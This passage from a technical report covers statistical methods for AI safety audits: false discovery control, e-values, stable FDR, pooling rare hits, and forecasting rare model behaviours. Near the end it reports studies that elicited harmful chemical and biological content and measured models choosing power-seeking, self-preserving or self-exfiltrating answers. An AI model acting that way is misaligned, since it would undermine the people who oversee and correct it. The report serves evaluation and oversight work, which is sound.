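The false discovery figures also need care because the simulation reuses the noise from the real dataset. This preserves the correlations between genes, but it also means that most of the chance patterns are the same in all 250 replications. For ordinary BH, the first and third quartiles of the number of false discoveries are both 8. The figures are therefore closer to the false discovery proportion in one dataset than to the FDR, which is an average over many datasets.

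Mercaldo and Blume then applied the method to real leukaemia data from 72 patients and 7,128 genes, using 500 bootstrap samples. They used a looser cutoff of 0.1 for the average p-value and also required a good fit, which left 22 genes. The gene with the lowest average p-value (0.057) was not among the top 50 in the original study of these data, but an earlier experiment on mouse leukaemia cells had linked it to how the cells mature. This is encouraging for that gene, but one success at the top of the list can't show what share of the other 21 are false.

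An average of p-values is also not itself a p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their averages bunch towards 0.5, as the leukaemia results show. A cutoff of 0.05 on the average therefore doesn't give a 5% chance of a false flag, and the paper doesn't derive the actual chance.

The empirical null would be of little use in the audit in any case. In a round of 200-prompt batches, nearly all the behaviours have zero hits, so the statistics vary too little to estimate a null distribution. The auditor also doesn't need to estimate one, because it can be calculated from the tolerance rate with the binomial formula.

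### Bounds that do exist

The theory that comes closest to a guarantee for subbagged tests is the bound on false selections in stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved for half-size subsamples. Bradic proves a similar bound for much smaller subsamples. The setting is the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by setting most coefficients to exactly zero. Bradic's procedure cuts the data into disjoint blocks and runs the lasso several times on each block with random weights on the observations. It takes the union of the variables selected within a block, keeps those that appear in all m blocks of a group, and then takes a vote over the groups. The procedure finds all the relevant variables with high probability, and the expected number of false selections is at most a constant times

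(Ks/N)ᵐ / pᵐ⁻¹,

where K is the number of reweightings, s the number of relevant variables, N the block size and p the total number of variables. More reweightings raise the bound, since each adds variables to a union. Asking for agreement between more blocks lowers it when p is large, although Bradic notes that this costs true selections as well.

An auditor couldn't use this bound directly. It leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't give a number for any particular dataset. Like the original bound, it also assumes exchangeability and limits the count of false selections instead of their share.

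The paper's negative result is more relevant to an audit. Bradic shows that when the subsamples are much smaller than the dataset, existing forms of stability selection select either everything or nothing. Batches of 200 prompts have the same problem. A bad behaviour is flagged in 1.75% of batches, so a majority vote over many batches would flag nothing, while a rule that flags a behaviour if any batch does would flag everything, given enough batches.

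Half-size subsamples do allow a usable bound, and without exchangeability. As Bradic describes, Shah and Samworth's version of stability selection draws the subsamples in complementary pairs. In the audit, that means splitting the 4,000 responses for a behaviour into two halves of 2,000, many times over. The argument then takes only a few steps:

1. Let a be the probability that one half flags a behaviour that is within tolerance. If the responses are independent, the two halves of a pair both flag it with probability a².
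2. Suppose a share π of all the halves flag the behaviour. If π is above one half, some pairs must contain two flags, and the share of such pairs is at least 2π − 1.
3. The expected share of pairs with two flags is a². By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level t with probability at most μ/t), that share reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most a² / (2π − 1).

With a cutoff of two hits in 2,000, a is 1.75%. If the auditor flags a behaviour only when at least 80% of the halves do, each acceptable behaviour has at most a 0.051% chance of a false flag, so the 190 acceptable behaviours produce at most 0.097 false flags on average. The false discovery proportion cannot exceed the number of false flags, so the FDR is at most 9.7%, within the 10% target.

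The argument treats each behaviour separately, so it holds however the behaviours relate to one another. It assumes that the responses are independent and that the auditor fixes the cutoff and the 80% in advance. The bound is loose, since the true expected number of false flags is only 0.012.

A behaviour is flagged in at least 80% of the halves when it has at least five hits in the pool, so the whole procedure is equivalent to a cutoff of five hits in 4,000 responses. It finds 3.7 of the ten bad behaviours, whereas BH on the same responses needs only four hits and finds 5.7.

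## Which ways of combining runs keep the false discovery guarantee?

Lists of flags are hard to combine because the error rate of the combined list depends on how the runs are related. E-values are easier to combine. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis.

An e-value can be read as the result of a bet. An auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis that a behaviour is within tolerance, at odds that are fair or worse than fair if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the money the auditor ends with. If the behaviour is within tolerance, the auditor makes no profit on average, so a large sum is evidence that the behaviour is above tolerance. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending with 1/α dollars or more in that case is at most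 α, so an auditor who flags a behaviour at 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of a false flag.

In the running example, a natural bet is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each response is at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and at the tolerance rate of 1 in 10,000. Every hit multiplies the money by 10, and every other response multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. A batch of 200 turns one dollar into 84 cents if it has no hits, $8.36 if it has one and $84 if it has two. At the tolerance rate the expected result is exactly one dollar, and at lower rates it is less. The auditor doesn't need to know how common the bad behaviours are, because a poor guess in place of 1 in 1,000 reduces power but leaves the e-value valid.

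### When to multiply and when to average

If batches are independent, the auditor can multiply their e-values, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a weaker sufficient condition: under the null hypothesis, each new e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Multiplying the e-values from all twenty batches in the example gives the likelihood ratio for the full 4,000 responses, which is 274 for a behaviour with four hits.

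Multiplying e-values is invalid when runs share responses. If an auditor counts the same batch twice, this squares its e-value, and the expected value for a behaviour whose rate equals the tolerance rises from 1 to about 5. Random halves of one pool share about half their responses, so multiplying their e-values would also exaggerate the evidence.

Averaging the e-values is valid however the runs overlap, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. It is like dividing the dollar equally among the runs at the start. However, evidence doesn't accumulate across runs. If a behaviour has one hit in each of four batches and none in the other sixteen, the average of its twenty e-values is only 2.3.

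Multiplying e-values also lets the auditor stop early in response to the results. The product is still a valid e-value because no strategy for leaving a fair game makes it profitable on average. Ordinary p-values lack this property. Suppose an auditor recalculates a behaviour's p-value after every batch, using all the responses so far, and flags the behaviour as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. A behaviour at tolerance then has a 7.5% chance of being flagged over twenty batches, compared with 0.8% if the auditor tests only once, at the end. For the same behaviour, the chance that the product of e-values ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the auditor decides to run more batches after seeing the first twenty.

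### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure turns e-values into a list of flags. For m behaviours and a target q:

1. Compute an e-value for each behaviour and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the i-th largest e-value with m/(qi).
3. Find the largest i whose e-value is at or above its threshold. Flag that behaviour and every behaviour with a larger e-value. If there is no such i, flag nothing.

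To see that this controls the FDR, suppose the procedure flags R behaviours. Each of them has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so the 1/R that a false flag adds to the false discovery proportion is at most q/m times that behaviour's e-value. The false discovery proportion is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all behaviours within tolerance. The expected value of that sum is at most the number of such behaviours, so the FDR is at most q times their share of the list, or 9.5% in the example.

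This argument holds however the e-values are related, but BH requires independence or positive regression dependence (PRDS), as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) explains. Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for one true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be smaller.

The extra safety reduces power. With 200 behaviours and a 10% target, e-BH flags a single behaviour only if its e-value is at least 2,000, two behaviours only if each has at least 1,000, and so on. The table shows how many behaviours must have at least the given number of hits before e-BH flags them, first using the e-value from all 4,000 responses and then using the average e-value across all half-size subsamples.

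| Hits in 4,000 | E-value, all responses | Behaviours needed | Average e-value, half-size subsamples | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 74 | 28 | 73 |
| 4 | 274 | 8 | 151 | 14 |
| 5 | 2,739 | 1 | 833 | 3 |
| 6 | 27,417 | 1 | 4,580 | 1 |

On the full data, e-BH finds 4.1 of the ten bad behaviours on average, compared with 5.7 for BH, and its actual FDR is about 0.8%. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also reports that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target and loses power as a result. This happens because e-BH is equivalent to running BH with 1/e as the p-value, where e is the e-value, and 1/e is conservative. For four hits, 1/e is 0.0037, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.0008.

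The older way to handle arbitrary dependence is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which runs BH with the target divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 200 behaviours the divisor is about 5.9, and the corrected procedure finds 3.7 of the ten. So e-BH does slightly better here if, as far as the auditor knows, the dependence between behaviours could take any form.

The right-hand columns show a form of subbagging that does guarantee FDR control. The auditor computes an e-value for each behaviour on each subsample, averages each behaviour's e-values across subsamples, and applies e-BH once to the averages. The guarantee holds even when the subsamples overlap. This method finds 3.6 of the ten bad behaviours, about the same as the 80% vote over complementary halves but fewer than e-BH on the undivided data. Averaging is more useful when the runs differ for reasons other than subsampling, such as random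 steps in the analysis.

### Turning lists of flags into e-values

An auditor may have only the lists of flagged behaviours from earlier runs, without the evidence behind them. If a run controls its FDR at β and flags R of m behaviours, the auditor can give each flagged behaviour the value m/(βR) and every other behaviour zero. The values of the behaviours within tolerance then sum to m/β times the false discovery proportion, and the expected value of this sum is at most m. The proof for e-BH uses only this bound, so the individual values needn't be e-values in the strict sense. The bound also holds when the values are averaged over any number of runs. In an overview of this work, Ren notes that any procedure with FDR control can be written as e-BH with suitable e-values.

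Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, developed the approach for a method of finding which variables help to predict an outcome. The knockoff method gives each variable a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect of its own on the outcome. Each real variable gets a score that is positive if it looks more important than its copy. For an irrelevant variable, a positive and a negative score are equally likely, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method selects all variables with scores of at least T, where T is the lowest threshold that satisfies

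(1 + number of scores ≤ −T) / (number of scores ≥ T) ≤ target.

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same data can select different variables. An earlier version of derandomised knockoffs kept the variables that enough runs selected, but it only bounded the expected number of false discoveries. Ren and Barber instead give each selected variable an e-value of p / (1 + number of scores ≤ −T), where p is the number of variables. They average these e-values over the runs and apply e-BH. This keeps the FDR of the final list at or below the e-BH target for any number of runs.

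The individual runs need a stricter target than the final list. Suppose there are s real effects, all strong enough that every run selects them. At a 10% target, each run also selects about s/9 irrelevant variables, which differ from run to run. Each real effect then has an average e-value of about 9p/s. To select only the s real effects, e-BH at 10% requires each to have an average e-value of at least 10p/s, so it selects nothing. Ren and Barber found that giving each run half the final target worked well in their simulations.

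In those simulations, with 50 runs per dataset, derandomised knockoffs had about the same power as a single run when effects were strong, and less when they were weak. Its lists varied much less between repetitions, and its FDR was lower. Ren and Barber analysed 219 mutations in HIV samples for links to resistance to the drug lopinavir. When they repeated the entire derandomised procedure 50 times, it selected nearly every mutation either almost always or almost never, whereas results for many of them varied between single knockoff runs.

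For weak tests, the conversion loses too much information. Suppose the auditor runs BH at 5% on each of the twenty batches, converts the lists to e-values and applies e-BH at 10%. e-BH flags k behaviours only if each has an average e-value of at least m/(0.1k). Since the values from each non-empty list add up to m/0.05, at least ten lists must be non-empty. In the example, a list is non-empty only 19% of the time, so ten or more are non-empty in about one audit in 500. The product of the original e-values is far more powerful because it also uses the single hits that BH left off the lists.

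### A consensus ranking

Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, try to recover the power that averaging loses. Their method, the FDR Stabilizer, works as follows:

1. Run a procedure with FDR control M times and record the score of every hypothesis and the number of discoveries in each run.
2. Combine the scores of each hypothesis, for example by taking their mean or median, and rank the hypotheses by the result.
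3. Average the number of discoveries over the runs and round up to a whole number.
4. Select that many hypotheses from the top of the ranking.

Sun and colleagues present the last step as e-BH applied to "stabilized e-values", but prove that it amounts to taking the top of the ranking. The stabilized values may break the bound on expected values that the e-BH proof relies on, so the FDR guarantee doesn't carry over automatically. Instead, Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR exceeds that of the original procedure by at most

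(1/κ) × (2p(δ + b) + 1/s + a term that shrinks as M grows).

Here κ is a lower bound on the power of the original procedure, p is the number of hypotheses and s is the number of real effects. δ is the average probability that a true null hypothesis outranks a real effect, and b measures any further ranking errors from combining the scores. Control at the target level is therefore asymptotic and requires many real effects and an almost perfect ranking.

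The bound is useless for the running example. If the score is the number of hits, an acceptable behaviour outranks a bad one with probability about 1.2%. With 200 behaviours, 2pδ is then about 4.7, but an FDR can never exceed 1.

Rounding up can also cause a real failure. If all 200 of a model's behaviours are exactly at tolerance and BH is run at 10% on 100 random halves of the data, a single half produces a flag in just over 1% of audits, but at least one of the 100 halves does so in more than 14%. In those audits the average number of discoveries is above zero, so the Stabilizer rounds it up and flags at least one behaviour, which is always a false discovery. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that there are real effects to find, which a safety auditor can't assume.

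Sun and colleagues report that, in regression simulations with continuous scores and 50 real effects, the Stabilizer kept the FDR below the 10% target and usually had more power than the alternatives. When effects were weak, derandomised knockoffs had almost no power and multiple data splitting exceeded the target. In a simulation based on 1,000 genetic markers from 292 tomato varieties, the power of derandomised knockoffs fell to zero with 80 real effects, while the Stabilizer retained some. These results support using the Stabilizer where the ranking is reliable, but a reliable ranking is hard to achieve when most behaviours have zero or one hit.

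### Weights instead of flags

*The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) gives each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a final yes/no decision. An investigator could use these weights to divide effort between possible follow-up studies. The stable false discovery proportion is the total weight on true null hypotheses divided by the total weight on all hypotheses, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. The stable FDR is the average of this proportion over repetitions of the study. If all weights are 0 or 1, it equals the ordinary FDR.

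To combine B runs, each with its own FDR guarantee:

1. In each run, give every selected hypothesis 1 divided by the number of discoveries in that run, and every other hypothesis zero.
2. Average these values over the runs, counting an empty run as all zeros. Call the average for hypothesis i dᵢ.
3. If every run made a discovery, divide all the dᵢ by the largest of them, so that the top weight is 1. If some run was empty, leave them as they are.

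The stable FDR of the result equals the average of the runs' ordinary FDRs. The dᵢ add up to the share of runs that made a discovery. If that share is below 1, the weights are the dᵢ themselves and the denominator is 1. If it is exactly 1, rescaling multiplies each weight and their total by the same factor, so hypothesis i's share of the total is still dᵢ. Either way, the stable false discovery proportion is the sum of dᵢ over the true null hypotheses. By the construction in steps 1 and 2, this sum is the average of the runs' false discovery proportions, and taking expected values gives the result. This holds however much the runs overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how its parts are related.

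A small example from Ramdas shows why dividing by the number of discoveries is essential. Of three hypotheses, only the first is a real effect. All 20 runs select it, and in each dataset one run, chosen uniformly at random, also selects the two false ones. Each run therefore has a false discovery proportion of 2/3 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise, so its FDR is 1/30. The raw selection frequencies are always 1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the false hypotheses' share of the total is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11. This share is higher than 1/30 because raw averaging gives too much weight to the run that selects all three hypotheses, which is the only run with mistakes. Ramdas's method gives each false hypothesis 1/60 and the real one 29/30 before rescaling, so the false share is 1/30.

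Raw frequencies can give a stable FDR far above the target, even with ordinary BH. In one of Ramdas's simulations, every run selects ten real effects and has a 10% chance of also selecting a block of 90 false ones, so each run's FDR is 9%. Over 120 correlated runs, the raw frequencies have a stable FDR of about 20%, while the normalised weights stay at 9%. If all runs have the same number of discoveries, raw frequencies keep the stable FDR within the target. If the longest list of discoveries is at most c times as long as the shortest, and the runs in a study are either all empty or all non-empty, the stable FDR of the raw frequencies is at most c times the target.

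Ramdas applied the method to 7,129 gene-expression measurements (probes) from 38 leukaemia patients, looking for differences between two types of the disease. The 120 runs all used BH at 10% but varied the treatment of weak measurements, the test statistic and the subset of patients. The number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951. The 66 probes that every run selected received a weight of 1, the 4,655 that no run selected received a weight of 0, and the other 2,408 received weights in between.

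In a separate group of 34 patients, 5.5% of the probes with weights up to 0.25 again showed a significant difference in the same direction, compared with 51.3% of those with weights above 0.75. The weights therefore help predict which findings will replicate. Normalisation made little difference, as probes that replicated received 32.9% of the total weight with normalised weights, 31.3% with raw frequencies and 30.3% with a single BH analysis. Failure to replicate in 34 patients doesn't prove that a finding was false, so these figures can't confirm the stable FDR.

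The guarantee applies only if each run is valid. Random subsampling without replacement meets this condition when the observations are independent, because the subsample is a smaller sample from the same source. Bootstrap samples need a separate correction for repeated observations. The analyst must also fix the set of runs in advance rather than adding runs until the weights look right.

Subsampling also reduces power. In a simulation with eight real effects, BH on all 80 observations found 6.7 of them on average. With 40 subsamples of 64 observations, the weights on the real effects summed to only 5.1.

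In the running example, with 100 random halves and a cutoff of three hits, the weights have a stable FDR of 5.7%, the same as the FDR of one half, whereas the union of the same lists has an FDR of 15%. But an auditor who flags every behaviour with a positive weight gets the union again, with its 15% FDR. Ramdas warns that any later yes/no selection needs its own error analysis. Running e-BH on the weights is one valid way to select, but if the runs and the final list have the same target, it flags nothing unless every run made a discovery and all the positive weights are equal. Stable FDR therefore suits an auditor who needs to divide a budget for further testing, but not one who must decide whether a model passes.

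When most runs are empty, the stable FDR and the ordinary FDR are both low because empty runs count as zero. For the twenty batches of 200, the stable FDR is 3.4%, but roughly 17% of the total weight goes to behaviours within tolerance. An auditor who spends a fixed budget in proportion to these weights would waste much more than 3.4% of it.

### Combining p-values

Twice the average of several p-values for the same null hypothesis is also a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on one another. To prove this for a chosen level α, let g(p) be 2 − 2p/α when p is below α and zero otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, g(p) has an expected value of at most α, and so does its average over the runs. Because g is convex, that average is at least 1 whenever the average p-value is α/2 or less. By Markov's inequality, the average p-value is therefore α/2 or less with probability at most α.

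Doubling the average p-value loses a lot of power when hits are rare. If a behaviour has four hits in the pool, about 6% of the half-size subsamples contain none of them and have a p-value of 1, which alone keeps the average above 0.06. Twice the full average is 0.23, compared with a p-value of 0.0008 from the undivided data. For BH at 10% to flag a behaviour on its own, the behaviour would need about 15 hits, but a bad behaviour has four on average. BH still needs its usual conditions on the dependence between behaviours.

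Guo and Shah's rank-transformed subsampling is less conservative because it estimates how the combined statistic varies under the null hypothesis, rather than guarding against every possible dependence between runs. The analyst repeats the set of runs on many smaller subsamples, replaces the resulting statistics with their ranks, and maps those ranks to the known null distribution of a single run. This keeps the dependence between runs but removes most of the effect of a real signal, which would otherwise make the estimated null distribution too wide and reduce power. The error rate approaches the nominal level only as both the dataset and the subsamples become large. A behaviour at tolerance has 0.4 expected hits in 4,000 responses, so most of the smaller subsamples would contain no hits, leaving almost nothing to rank.

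An auditor can also fall back on splitting the overall target FDR, q, between the runs and taking the union of their discoveries, as long as the runs' targets add up to q. *Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control* (Xie and Lederer, 2021) recommends about five runs with targets of q, q/2, q/4 and so on, which add up to nearly 2q. With q set to 10%, five runs guarantee only an FDR of at most 19.4%, although the FDR stayed close to that of a single run in the paper's simulations.

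Splitting the false discovery budget across runs reduces power less with overlapping halves than with small batches. With 100 random halves, each run gets a target of 0.1%, and in practice BH flags a behaviour when a half contains five hits. The union finds 3.6 of the ten bad behaviours on average, compared with 0.22 for the twenty batches.

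## Can many small audit runs of one model be pooled this way?

An auditor needs none of these combination rules in the most favourable case, where the model stays fixed, every batch draws its prompts independently from one distribution, the model answers each prompt once, and the grader makes no mistakes. The auditor can then pool the twenty batches for a behaviour and count the hits. That count contains all the information in the pool about the behaviour's rate, so no scheme of subsampling and voting can beat a test based on it.

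### Why the count is enough

Under these conditions, every response has the same probability p of being a hit. A record of n responses with k hits in a particular order therefore has probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This depends on the number of hits, k, but not on where they fall. Once the auditor knows k, every arrangement of the hits is equally likely, whatever the value of p. This makes k a sufficient statistic for p.

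If a behaviour has four hits in its 4,000 responses, the hits fall in four different batches about 73% of the time, whether the behaviour's true rate is 1 in 1,000 or at the tolerance. How the hits are spread across batches therefore gives no information about the rate, although it can cast doubt on the assumptions. All four hits would land in the same batch only about once in 8,000 times, so an auditor who saw that should suspect that something links those responses.

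Subbagging therefore cannot achieve more than is possible with only the number of hits for each behaviour. An auditor who had only those counts could assign the hits at random to 4,000 blank responses and run any subbagging procedure on the result. Because the hits in the real records are also arranged at random, the procedure would have exactly the same power and false discovery rate on the invented records as on the real ones.

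The link to the count is easy to write down. If a pool of n responses has k hits, a random subsample of m responses contains j of them with probability

C(k, j) × C(n − k, m − j) / C(n, m).

If each run's output depends only on the hits in its subsample, the average output over all subsamples depends only on k. If the auditor draws only some of the subsamples, the average is the same function of k plus noise from the draw. If k is zero, no subsample contains a hit, however many the auditor draws.

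Flagging the highest counts also gives the most power for a given chance of a false flag, whichever rate r above the tolerance t the auditor has in mind. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test flags the highest likelihood ratios. For any such r, the likelihood ratio (r/t)ᵏ((1 − r)/(1 − t))ⁿ⁻ᵏ rises with the count k, so the highest counts have the highest ratios.

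Counts are whole numbers, so the test can have a false-flag probability of 0.79% (flagging at three or more hits) or 0.078% (at four or more), but nothing in between. Random subsampling can produce intermediate values, because a behaviour with three hits may pass the vote on one draw and fail on the next. Tossing a coin to decide whether to flag each behaviour with exactly three hits also does this, giving a false-flag probability of 0.43% and a power of 66%, but neither kind of randomness adds evidence about the behaviour.

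Relabelling, aggregating or reformatting an evaluation's raw results cannot increase the evidence in them. Kaur (2026) makes this general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

### The rules compared on the same 4,000 responses

Pooling helps a great deal because the pool is twenty times as large as a batch. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio, which is also the e-value, for a behaviour with exactly the stated number of hits.

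| Hits in 4,000 | Chance of at least this many, at tolerance | Chance of at least this many, at 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 98.2% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 90.9% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.79% | 76.2% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.078% | 56.7% | 274 |
| 5 | 0.0061% | 37.1% | 2,739 |

At a 10% false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure flags a behaviour with four hits if at least two behaviours have four or more. This lets it find about 57% of the bad behaviours, compared with 1.75% from a single batch.

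Subsampling can make evidence look stronger than it is. Three hits in a half-size subsample have a p-value of 0.0011, but flagging a behaviour when any of 100 such subsamples contains three hits amounts to flagging it when the full pool contains three. The correct p-value is therefore 0.0079, about seven times as large.

The valid alternatives are too conservative. The e-BH procedure usually needs five hits to flag a behaviour, which gives it a power of about 37%. Four hits are enough in the occasional audit where many behaviours have that many, and this raises the average power to 41%. Averaging the e-value over half-size subsamples reduces power further. An extra hit multiplies the full-pool e-value by ten, but a random half contains that hit only about half the time, so the average grows by a factor of about (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5.

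Stable FDR, applied to the lists from the twenty batches, keeps its guarantee but reports little. About 81% of the lists are empty, and a behaviour that only one batch flags gets a weight of 1/20. The average weight of a bad behaviour is 0.016, and about 70% of bad behaviours get no weight. Ramdas's rescaling step does not help, because in practice some of the twenty lists are always empty.

### When batch results are still worth combining

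An auditor may be unable to pool transcripts because a developer cannot share them for privacy or security reasons. Williams and colleagues, for example, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but published only aggregate rates and comparisons. Aggregate results can be enough for a pooled test. If several teams test the same behaviour on the same prompt distribution, each needs to report only how many responses it graded and how many were hits. These counts can be added without losing any information the pooled test needs, but much of it is lost if teams share only their flags, as the union of the twenty batch lists showed.

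Batches may also use different tests. One team might count hits while another compares severity scores, so their results would not be directly comparable. If both test the same null hypothesis, they can convert their results to e-values. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, advise converting each p-value separately and then merging the e-values, instead of merging the p-values and converting the result. The conversion uses a "calibrator", a decreasing function, such as 1/(2√p), whose average over a uniformly distributed p-value is at most 1.

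This conversion loses much of the evidence when hits are rare. A batch with one hit has a p-value of 0.0198, which becomes an e-value of 3.6, and an empty batch has a p-value of 1, which becomes 0.5. If four of the twenty batches have one hit each and the rest have none, the product of the converted values is 0.002, compared with 274 for the likelihood ratios. The conversion is valid but very conservative here, because the e-value it gives for a behaviour at tolerance averages only 0.57 per batch. A likelihood ratio is therefore the better choice for teams that can agree on one beforehand.

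Repeated analysis is most useful when the statistic involves a random step. Suppose an auditor trains a detector on half the responses and tests what it finds on the other half. A different split would give a different detector and might change the verdict. The sufficiency argument no longer applies, because the procedure uses the text of the responses as well as the hit count. Averaging e-values over many splits makes the result depend much less on the choice of split and keeps the guarantee, provided that every split tests the same null hypothesis. Keeping only the best split loses the guarantee. Ramdas warns that the smallest of several valid p-values is generally not a valid p-value, and with twenty independent ones it falls below 5% about 64% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

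An auditor can also use subsampling to estimate how far to trust a smaller evaluation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) takes responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, draws some of the 20 without replacement, and compares their majority label with that of the full set. A single response agrees with the full set 92.5% of the time, and three responses agree 95% of the time. This is a sensible use of subsamples, because the full data serve as the standard and the subsamples only show what a smaller test would have missed. The majority label would miss rare behaviours, though, because it counts a prompt as safe when one response in 20 is harmful.

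### What no hits in 4,000 responses allows

About 67% of the behaviours at tolerance and 1.8% of the bad ones have no hits in the whole pool. That is an average of 127 behaviours at tolerance and 0.18 bad ones per audit.

For a behaviour with no hits in n responses, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 4,000 responses, the bound is 7.5 in 10,000. This excludes the 1 in 1,000 rate of the bad behaviours in the example, but it is 7.5 times the tolerance. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that the bounds for all 200 behaviours hold, a Bonferroni correction raises the bound for a behaviour with no hits to 2.1 in 1,000, which no longer excludes a rate of 1 in 1,000.

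Averaging the bounds from small runs gives a looser bound than pooling the runs. Each clean batch of 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5%, and the average of twenty such bounds is still 1.5%. Averaging the bounds from half-size subsamples of the pool gives 0.15%, twice the 0.075% from the full pool.

The lower end of the range is no more helpful. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the exact binomial interval has a lower bound of zero when there are no harmful samples, and that getting a non-zero lower bound takes an exceedingly large number of samples when the true rate is small. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower bound exceeds the tolerance rate only with at least three hits.

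Kaur's measure of evidence makes a clean result look more favourable, as long as the auditor states which two rates it is meant to separate. A clean pool is 37 times as likely if the behaviour occurs at the tolerance rate as it is if the behaviour occurs at 1 in 1,000. In Kaur's units this is 5.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 37), exactly twenty times the 0.26 bits from one clean batch. But the same clean pool is only 1.5 times as likely at the tolerance rate as at twice that rate. Raising that ratio to ten would take about 23,000 clean responses.

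Kaur also notes that a single harmful output can count in a model's favour if the unsafe hypothesis predicts more of them, as happens in the running example. The batch with the hit, taken alone, gives a likelihood ratio of 8.4 in favour of the bad rate. The other nineteen batches are clean and bring the ratio for the whole pool down to 0.27, so one hit across all twenty is mild evidence that the behaviour is within tolerance.

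Kaur calculates that larger benchmarks cannot solve the problem for very rare harms. If an evaluator can run only 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds that a model's harm rate is half the feared rate rather than the full rate, unless the feared rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. A procedure that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply would help more than extra prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

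### Forecasting from near misses

If reanalysing the same hits adds nothing, an auditor can try to learn more from each query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows the behaviour. Two queries may both draw refusals when tried once, and an auditor who only counts hits would treat them alike, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

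The method forecasts how high these probabilities will go among many more queries than the evaluation contains:

1. Draw m evaluation queries from the distribution expected in deployment and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
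4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, those values behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of that tail is close to linear. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p follows a power law in the number of queries, n. Suppose the top query in 100 has −log p = 20 (a probability of 2 in a billion) and the top query in 1,000 has −log p = 10 (about 5 in 100,000). Each tenfold increase in queries halves −log p, so the forecast for the top query in 10,000 is 5, a probability of about 0.7%.

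Jones and colleagues use this tail to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once.

Their main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which takes a single pass through the model. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

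The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the forecasts. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response among up to 500,000 queries, made from 1,000 evaluation queries, missed by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

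Results were better where the probabilities were higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that usable instructions would contain. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, but it rose to 0.19 when no evaluation prompt had yet made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

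The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution, and the experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. It also gives no error bars, which is the main obstacle for an audit of 200 behaviours because BH and e-BH can't use a forecast without a known error rate.

### Tests of the forecast and later methods

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts, with much less encouraging results. The prompts were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and each was scored by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model (median over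 repeated draws). Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

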